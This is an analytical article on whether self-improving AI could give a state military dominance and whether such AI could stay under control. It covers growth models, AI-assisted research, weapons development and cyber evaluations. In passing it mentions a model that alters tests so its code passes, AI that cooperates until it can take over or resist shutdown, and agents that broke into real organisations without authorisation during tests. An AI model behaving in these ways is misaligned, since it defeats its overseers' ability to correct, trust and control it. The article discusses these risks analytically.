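# Military uses of self-improving AI, and whether such systems could be controlled

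## The terms and the argument in outline

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Armed forces take an interest in it because AI that improved quickly might soon give its owner better weapons, faster targeting and sounder strategy than any rival could match. Writers on AI and security have built an argument on that possibility, and it runs roughly as follows:

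1. AI may come to improve itself quickly.
2. Its owner would get superior weapons, targeting and strategy from it.
3. The first state to reach that point could dominate all the others.
4. Governments that fear coming second will therefore accept some chance of catastrophe.
5. The system they end up with might not be controllable.

No state is known to have the kind of system this argument describes. Militaries use AI every day, but most of it has little to do with self-improvement.

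### How the claims fit together

Human researchers still choose which ideas to try, run the experiments and decide what goes into the next AI model, although developers report that their models now do a growing share of this work. Full recursive self-improvement would begin when AI systems did most or all of it.

Recursive self-improvement would be steady if each generation of AI took a year to build the next. But if the first generation took twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, each taking half as long as the last, then on paper an unlimited number of generations would fit within two years. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement of this kind, in which each advance makes the next come sooner, so that capability grows very fast. In practice, a shortage of chips or energy, or the time that experiments take, would stop the series at some point, and much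 of the dispute is about where that point lies.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so he argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument has a gap, because a machine might be able to design a better one and still need longer for each design than for the one before, in which case there would be no explosion.

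Superintelligence, the usual word today for what Good had in mind, means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists.

The step from research to weapons rests on projections. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects them from sources including the US research institute RAND and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The projections include new weapons of mass destruction, very large drone swarms, an AI-driven surge in factory output, and "fog-of-war machines" that would leave an enemy unable to trust its own battlefield information. The most important for nuclear powers are missile defences and cyberattacks strong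 enough to cancel a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Missile submarines on patrol are the standard example of this capability, because they could still retaliate after an attacker destroyed every base and silo on land.

A state that could do all this would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other actors, including nuclear powers. This requires far more than military superiority. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

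According to the reasoning that Amadori and colleagues set out, a small head start is enough for dominance because, once AI does the research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. But exponential growth alone does not make a short lead overwhelming. If two rivals both grow at the same rate $g$, and one runs a time $\tau$ behind the other, the absolute gap widens but the leader's capability stays at $e^{g\tau}$ times the follower's. A short lead becomes overwhelming only if growth is extremely fast (at a tenfold gain every month, a three-month lead is a factor of a thousand) or if the growth rate itself keeps rising. The follower must also be unable to erase the lead by theft or imitation.

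Two terms from security studies and risk analysis explain why states might run such a race anyway. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. If one government builds missile defences because it fears attack, its neighbour may believe it is preparing to strike first without fear of retaliation, and build more missiles. A tail risk is an outcome of low probability and extreme harm. A government that puts the chance of its AI programme ending in global disaster at 2 per cent, and the chance of a rival dominating it if it holds back at 30 per cent, may well go ahead. If the rival reasons from the same figures and the two risks are independent, the world faces a risk of almost 4 per cent, although each government accepted a risk of only 2 per cent.

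The last claim concerns alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators intend. If engineers train a model to write code that passes a set of tests, and it learns to alter the tests instead, the model is misaligned in a small way that the engineers can notice and correct. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system, even if they notice the misalignment.

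Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Governments act on what they believe, so fear of a rival's dominance could drive a race even if dominance is impossible. And if the system cannot be controlled, the state that builds it first gains no advantage.

### Autonomous weapons, general-purpose models and self-improving systems

Public debate often confuses three different technologies. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Israel's Harpy, an old example, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter. It needs no language model and cannot design its own successor.

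General-purpose models are the systems behind commercial chatbots, and the most capable at any given time are called frontier models. Militaries use general-purpose models largely for office work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for these models, in December 2025. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) counted over 1.6 million users in the platform's first six months. Those users also set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. An agent might search a set of contracts, extract the delivery dates and draft a reminder to each late supplier. The department's figures are evidence of wide adoption, but they don't measure the quality of the work.

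A self-improving system, in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, would be doing AI research. It would normally run in a developer's data centre, not on a battlefield. The same frontier model could still do both kinds of work, summarising reports for a general staff and writing training code for its successor at the company that made it. But evidence about one technology often has no bearing on another. When a drone strikes the wrong vehicle, this shows that its recognition software is unreliable, but not whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown. Some military systems also fall outside all three groups. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for instance, combines sensor data to detect objects and helps people choose targets.

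### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Recent US government terminology has made these distinctions harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's full text, reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already classed as artificial intelligence. The statute, quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, which includes spam filters as well as frontier models.

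Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their old wording, but the official meaning may change because the order asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. Trump's stated reason for the new name was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The Hindustan Times connects the new name with public hostility to AI, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on the technology.

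The armed services soon followed. The Navy applied the new terms at once to everything from letters to wargame documents. Its directive, as described in *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, repeats the statutory definition of AI. The Marine Corps told its personnel that rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use would not change with the name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use the technology to secure "decisive military superiority across every domain". According to the same announcement, in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence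 Office* (2026), existing programmes will continue without interruption.

The renaming therefore implies no new capability. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, makes the same point and adds that researchers and companies still use "superintelligence" for hypothetical future systems. She did find one practical change, which is that the office's redesigned website names only two officials, fewer than before. Pentagon spokespersons also would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. Both make it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for the system.

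### Three doctrines

People disagree about the whole argument largely because they disagree about how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether its operators will stay in charge of it. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on these points into three doctrines. Their scheme is useful but not neutral, because one of them, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They concede that many experts hedge between positions.

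The dominance doctrine accepts the argument up to its last claim. On this view, AI research is automated, the leader pulls away, and its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, with the operators in control throughout. Aschenbrenner is the clearest advocate of the doctrine, and he expects the winner's advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written more cautiously that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Neither man wants the lead for a surprise attack. Once the outcome was clear, Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on further development. But this settlement depends on the United States first winning the race, and he regards China as a formidable competitor and admits that the race could go the other way. Amadori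 and colleagues also question whether the winning state would remain politically stable, an issue often left out of the race argument.

Holders of the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and the power but disagree about control. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and think the likely result is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so nobody would win a military race. Some picture a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, while others picture governments and firms handing over one function after another until people no longer decide anything important. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the starkest form of the doctrine. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio treat extinction or disempowerment as a serious possibility without predicting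 it.

The remaining doctrine is that AI is an ordinary technology, though a very important one. Amadori and colleagues call it the "replacement doctrine" because its adherents expect machines to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. The category is loose, including both people who foresee nearly complete automation of work and people who foresee very little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are near the cautious end. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. For a defence ministry, AI would then be something like radar or the aeroplane. It could decide battles and put states that neglected it at a disadvantage, but rivals would still catch up.

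The US government's public language sounds closest to the dominance doctrine. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins at "Super Intelligence" is "the group that wins", and that he ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all" in the same speech. But the speech as reported is also consistent with seeing AI as a technology comparable to the jet engine, because nothing in it depends on machines that improve themselves or on a lead that could defeat a nuclear power. Leaders talked about winning in much the same way over steel, space and semiconductors.

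## How AI could speed up its own development

### The research cycle

AI developers improve their models through a cycle of experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. She writes code to test the idea on a small model, runs it, and judges whether the gain is real or a fluke. If it is real, developers include the change in the large training run that produces the next model. AI systems can take over any of these jobs, and when the new model does them better than the old one did, it helps developers make further improvements.

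Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of how far one developer has got in using AI to build AI. Writing code has changed most. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

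Claude is also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, misreports this result as Claude running its own operating code 52 times faster. The test also doesn't support his prediction that the innovation cycle will shrink from months to seconds.

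Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the human proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The results suggest that Claude could catch a fair number of researchers' mistakes, but they don't show that its judgement is as good as theirs.

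Agents have also attempted whole projects. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

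Kirgis and colleagues got a much worse result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. One plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's problem had a score to improve, which most research questions lack.

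Both leading US developers have since published broader measures. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. That month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

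AI can make individual researchers much faster without making research as a whole much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Yet its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released that September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both findings can be true because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes three-fifths of the work four times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if that three-fifths took no time, the whole would go only 2.5 times faster. Code review is already such a limit at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

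### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve its own software, the design of the chips it runs on, or the factories and machines that make those chips. Each kind of improvement creates a feedback loop, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, estimates that one turn of a loop takes anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving the process that trains a large model takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades.

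The chip design loop runs at an intermediate speed, because a better design can use existing factories but someone still has to manufacture the chips and install them in data centres. The fastest loops also tend to reach their limits first. Ord doubts that an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold would improve much if the model inside stayed the same.

Better models also earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips, though this feedback loop is slower. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often asked how AI could build chips fast enough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better software alone, running on existing chips, could be enough to cause one.

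### A model of the software loop

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let $R$ be all the research that has ever gone into that software. A simple model of technological progress relates them by

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

where $r$ is the return to research. If $r$ is 1, then doubling the total research doubles the level of software. A lower $r$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

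Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research per day, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto A$$

To double $A$, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but the AI is by then working twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the time for each doubling as a multiple of the last:

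$$2^{1/r}\div 2 = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

With $r = 1.25$, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last and takes 0.87 times as long, so doublings shorten by 13 per cent each. With $r = 0.8$, each needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so they lengthen by 19 per cent. The effect builds up quickly. If the first doubling takes six months:

| Return to research ($r$) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
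|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |

In the bottom row, AI does all of its own research and its progress still slows. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, which is the gap in I. J. Good's original argument. In the top row, an unlimited number of doublings would occur in slightly under four years, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

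*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more general version of this formula for its forecasts. It adds an exponent $p$, which makes the multiplier $2^{p(1/r-1)}$. The exponent allows for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel, and for research needing experiments as well as thought. With $p = 0.5$, the 13 per cent shortening becomes 7 per cent.

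To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software has become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson find that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put $r$ above 1. Davidson and Houlden adjust for the limited supply of computing power and other factors, and estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. That range includes both cases in the table and much more extreme ones.

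Their simulation starts from AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that software has a ceiling, and lower $r$ step by step until it reaches zero there. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that the process would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten years of progress in one. They say the exact numbers should not be trusted, and where the ceiling lies is largely guesswork.

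### If computing power stays fixed

The model holds computing power constant, an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. Developers are buying chips rapidly, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. More chips would add to any progress from the software loop.

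But artificial researchers need chips for their experiments too. If a company has ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each has a tenth as much computing power to test its ideas. Experiments took around 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10 per cent, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Davidson and Houlden assume that cleverer research can partly make up for fewer experiments. Nobody knows how far this is true, and the one attempt to measure it that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive.

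Eth and Davidson answer that experiments themselves get cheaper. Between 2012 and 2017 the computing power needed to run image recognition at a constant standard fell to an eighteenth of what it had been, so the same chips could do far more. This is a good reply if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. Often they may not be, because many of the best algorithmic improvements have paid off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability $C$ depends on software $A$ and training computing power $T$:

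$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better software adds nothing until more chips arrive. If this is even roughly true, the software loop cannot run far before it has to wait for factories to make more chips. The estimates of $r$ would also be too high, because they come from decades when computing power was constantly growing, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

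### Diminishing returns and the time each turn takes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility of an explosion seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they name his paper among the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad's main point is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An explosion would require growth to keep accelerating through many successive gains while the easy ideas ran out, and Thorstad thinks its advocates have given far too little evidence for such a strong claim.

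Thorstad adds that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially if one measures its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. This somewhat weakens Thorstad's example, but it also gives reason to doubt that an exponential curve on another AI benchmark shows an intelligence explosion.

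Thorstad's main point still stands. In the growth model, it is the claim that $r$ is, or will become, less than 1. By Davidson and Houlden's own figures, there is about a 40 per cent chance that $r$ is less than 1 from the start.

Ord's objection would apply even if $r$ were high. The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but each gain has to go through a full turn of the loop before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time. If a turn can never take less than a week, there are at most 52 turns in a year, each adding a finite amount. Capability could grow extremely fast, but it could not reach infinity at a definite date, as it does in the top row of the table.

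AI could go through infinitely many generations of self-improvement in a finite time only if the time per generation shrank towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Halving the time with each generation would be fast enough, whereas generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not be, because their total grows without limit. Training runs and experiments surely have some minimum length, so Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the work from people, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off.

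He does not find this reassuring, because even without an intelligence explosion, AI that made ordinary progress ten times faster would give the world a decade of progress every year.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

Faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI is driving it, since developers are also adding people and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

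Cunningham and colleagues, an economists' group whose lead author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, try to separate the two. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating with no extra staff or computing power. In their model this happens if

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{response of research to AI}\times\text{response of AI to software} > 1$$

The return to research, which is close to what $r$ measured above, is estimated at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for AI capability, and on that scale the response of AI to better software is estimated at about 6.5. The condition is then met if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent ($1/6.5 \approx 0.15$). One point is the difference between the consecutive versions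 Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points of progress since February 2025. This comes to about 9 per cent per point, too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think the figure is rising and could cross the threshold soon.

The calculation is the best available, but different inputs would reverse its conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues used an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold annual growth in a broader measure, which includes everything done after the first phase of training. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the acceleration would already have begun. The fourfold gain, however, is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers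 found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would reduce the 9 per cent to about 4. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That would mean research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. AI companies have most of the missing numbers but do not publish them.

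Forecasts vary widely. In a study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and software efficiency together) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong track records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The two forecasts concern different events, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times faster. In a September 2026 paper reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers wrote that tentative extrapolations suggested AI would automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

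Opinion in the wider field has been more stable. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to judge the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey predates the coding agents described above.

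### What a faster loop would do to a lead

If AI progressed at ten times its current pace, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of today's progress, provided the leader's improvements did not spread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that organisations that share improvements can become self-amplifying as a group even if none of them would be alone. Improvements could spread through published research, staff who change jobs and stolen model files, which would speed up progress for everyone without letting one organisation pull far ahead.

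A fast loop might also produce AI with uneven abilities. To improve itself, AI only has to get better at AI research, and much of that research consists of tasks whose results can be measured quickly, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than one across all fields. In that case, a military would benefit first in areas like cyber operations, and later in weapons that have to be physically built and tested.

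## Designing weapons with AI

So far AI has mainly sped up work done on computers, but most weapons also need factories, laboratories and test ranges. A state would therefore gain less military power from faster research if more of the remaining work is physical.

### From a design to a weapon in service

Engineers developing a new cruise missile first search for a design, varying the engine, airframe and materials until they find a combination with the right range, speed and cost. They simulate the best candidates on a computer, and then build prototypes and test them on the ground and in flight. The manufacturer then sets up a production line, which may need new machine tools, suppliers and skilled workers. In the last stage, fielding, the armed forces train crews, stock spare parts and work out how to use the missile with the rest of their equipment.

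AI could speed up the search enormously by making failed attempts cheap. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives an example from codebreaking. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of about $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the agents would be better value even if each of their ideas were a million times less likely to work. These figures are rough guesses, and the argument only works where checking an answer takes little time and money. A computer can quickly check a proposed codebreaking algorithm, but finding out whether an engine lasts a thousand hours usually requires running one.

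AI can also make simulation much faster. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model that reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. They estimate that faster computers alone would not have achieved this until 2045. The model learned to imitate the weather from past data, so it doesn't have to calculate the physics step by step. But weapons designers have much less data than forecasters, who can train a model on decades of observations and check each forecast within days. This kind of model is also least reliable for designs unlike any it has learned from.

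The later stages are much harder to speed up. The Pentagon's major weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending for Congress. Nuclear forces change even more slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

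### How much time faster design would save

The following example is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a weapon programme lasts ten years, with two years of design, three of testing, three of setting up production and two of fielding. If AI makes design 50 times faster and changes nothing else, the programme takes

$$\frac{2}{50} + 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.04 \text{ years}$$

Amdahl's law applies here too, but factories and test ranges, rather than code review, limit the overall speedup. Design now takes about two weeks, so even instant design would save only about two more weeks.

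| What becomes faster | Design | Testing | Production | Fielding | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Design, 50 times | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8.04 |
| Testing and production, 2 times | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Design, 50 times; testing and production, 2 times | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.04 |
| Design, 50 times; testing and production, 10 times | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.64 |

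Doubling the speed of testing and production saves more time than making design 50 times faster. If design were 50 times faster and robots and AI also made testing and production ten times faster, fielding would take up three-quarters of the programme.

The table treats the stages as separate, although a failed test sends engineers back to the design. Better designs could therefore shorten testing too. But faster designers might produce more prototypes than the test ranges could handle, so prototypes would wait longer to be tested.

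### Speeding up testing and production

The US government is trying to speed up several stages at once through the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, leads the programme. More than 15 agencies are participating, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The programme's list of research challenges grew from 26 to 33 in July 2026, and according to FedScoop the new ones include the design of weapon components.

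The Department of Energy aims to cut the time needed to develop conventional and nuclear weapons "from years to months", according to its *Genesis Mission* list. AI agents would set up simulations, plan the most informative tests and pick out the results that need an expert's attention, while engineers steered the process. The department also names large metal castings and forgings as a key bottleneck. AI can improve the design of a casting and reduce the number of failed attempts, but foundries still have to make the castings.

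The Department of Energy wants to test materials in "closed loops", a term from its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* fact sheet. AI would propose a material, robots would make and test it, and the result would guide the next proposal. Robots can work all night, but some tests are slow because they measure the effects of time. Engineers can heat a rocket propellant to make it age faster, but they then have to assume that heat does the same damage as years in storage. Factories also have to build the robots, so a state could not expand its automated laboratories as fast as it could copy software.

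The first physical product of Genesis is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA (2026) says that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing made its development seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than "traditional manufacturing". It did not say which project it used for comparison, or how much of the time and cost savings came from AI and how much from 3D printing. Aires Tide is a proof of concept and has not gone through the production and fielding that a weapon would need. Engineers still had to test its flight by dropping it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah.

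A smaller example comes from Oak Ridge, another of the department's laboratories, where researchers used Google's AlphaEvolve to make scientific programs run more efficiently. A job that could have taken months or years took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, but experts must still test and review the code before anyone uses it.

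Some of the delay in weapon programmes has little to do with engineering. In a June 2026 report, GAO blamed acquisition policies for not making standard the short, repeated development cycles that are the norm at leading companies. Its annual assessment found that 18 of 40 programmes on a Pentagon route meant to be rapid had started with immature technology. Few programmes had digital twins, virtual copies of a weapon that AI could use to replace some physical tests. Governments can move faster when they have to. In 1940 North American Aviation rolled out the prototype of the P-51 Mustang fighter 102 days after signing the contract, although a modern fighter is far more complicated.

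Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop in November 2026 that a lack of funding limited its impact. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon needs no production line, because copying a program costs almost nothing, and its makers can do much of their testing on simulated networks. Gains in AI should therefore lead to military capability sooner with cyber weapons than anywhere else. The attacker still has to learn how the target's network works and get in before the defenders repair the flaw the weapon exploits.

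The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. These results show that a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish, but they are weak evidence about a well-guarded military network because the simulated network had no defenders.

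In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model could reach this level by being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems, given only a general goal. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had launched the first model it treated as "High", the level below. Astra's rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Agents' skills do extend beyond simulations, since agents have broken into real organisations without authorisation during tests.

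Intelligence agencies may already be using such models. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. He also speculates, without testing the idea, that self-improving AI could invent and alter attacks in real time and break into military command systems. The same skill at finding flaws would help defenders repair them, so the advantage would depend partly on who acted first.

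### Drones and missiles

Many weapons now carry AI, which is different from being designed by AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 air, land and sea systems with AI-enabled or unmanned capabilities, and classes ten as deployed, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. They include Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly choose that target itself. These systems are evidence that states use AI in combat, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can shorten weapons development.

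Putting AI on board a weapon may lengthen testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that recognition software can fail in places that a person would find only slightly unfamiliar. If a military trains a drone's software on images from many climates but tests it only in temperate Europe, the drone may perform badly in the tropics. A conventional seeker has fewer ways to fail, and when it does fail, engineers can more easily work out why. Software updates can reach drones quickly, but each one may change how the drone behaves and require new tests.

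In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei speculates about a much larger force, in which an authoritarian state has "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" controlled by powerful AI. If a drone cost $500, a million would cost $500 million, which many states could afford. A billion would cost $500 billion, and factories would have to make a billion sets of motors, batteries and explosives before AI could coordinate the force.

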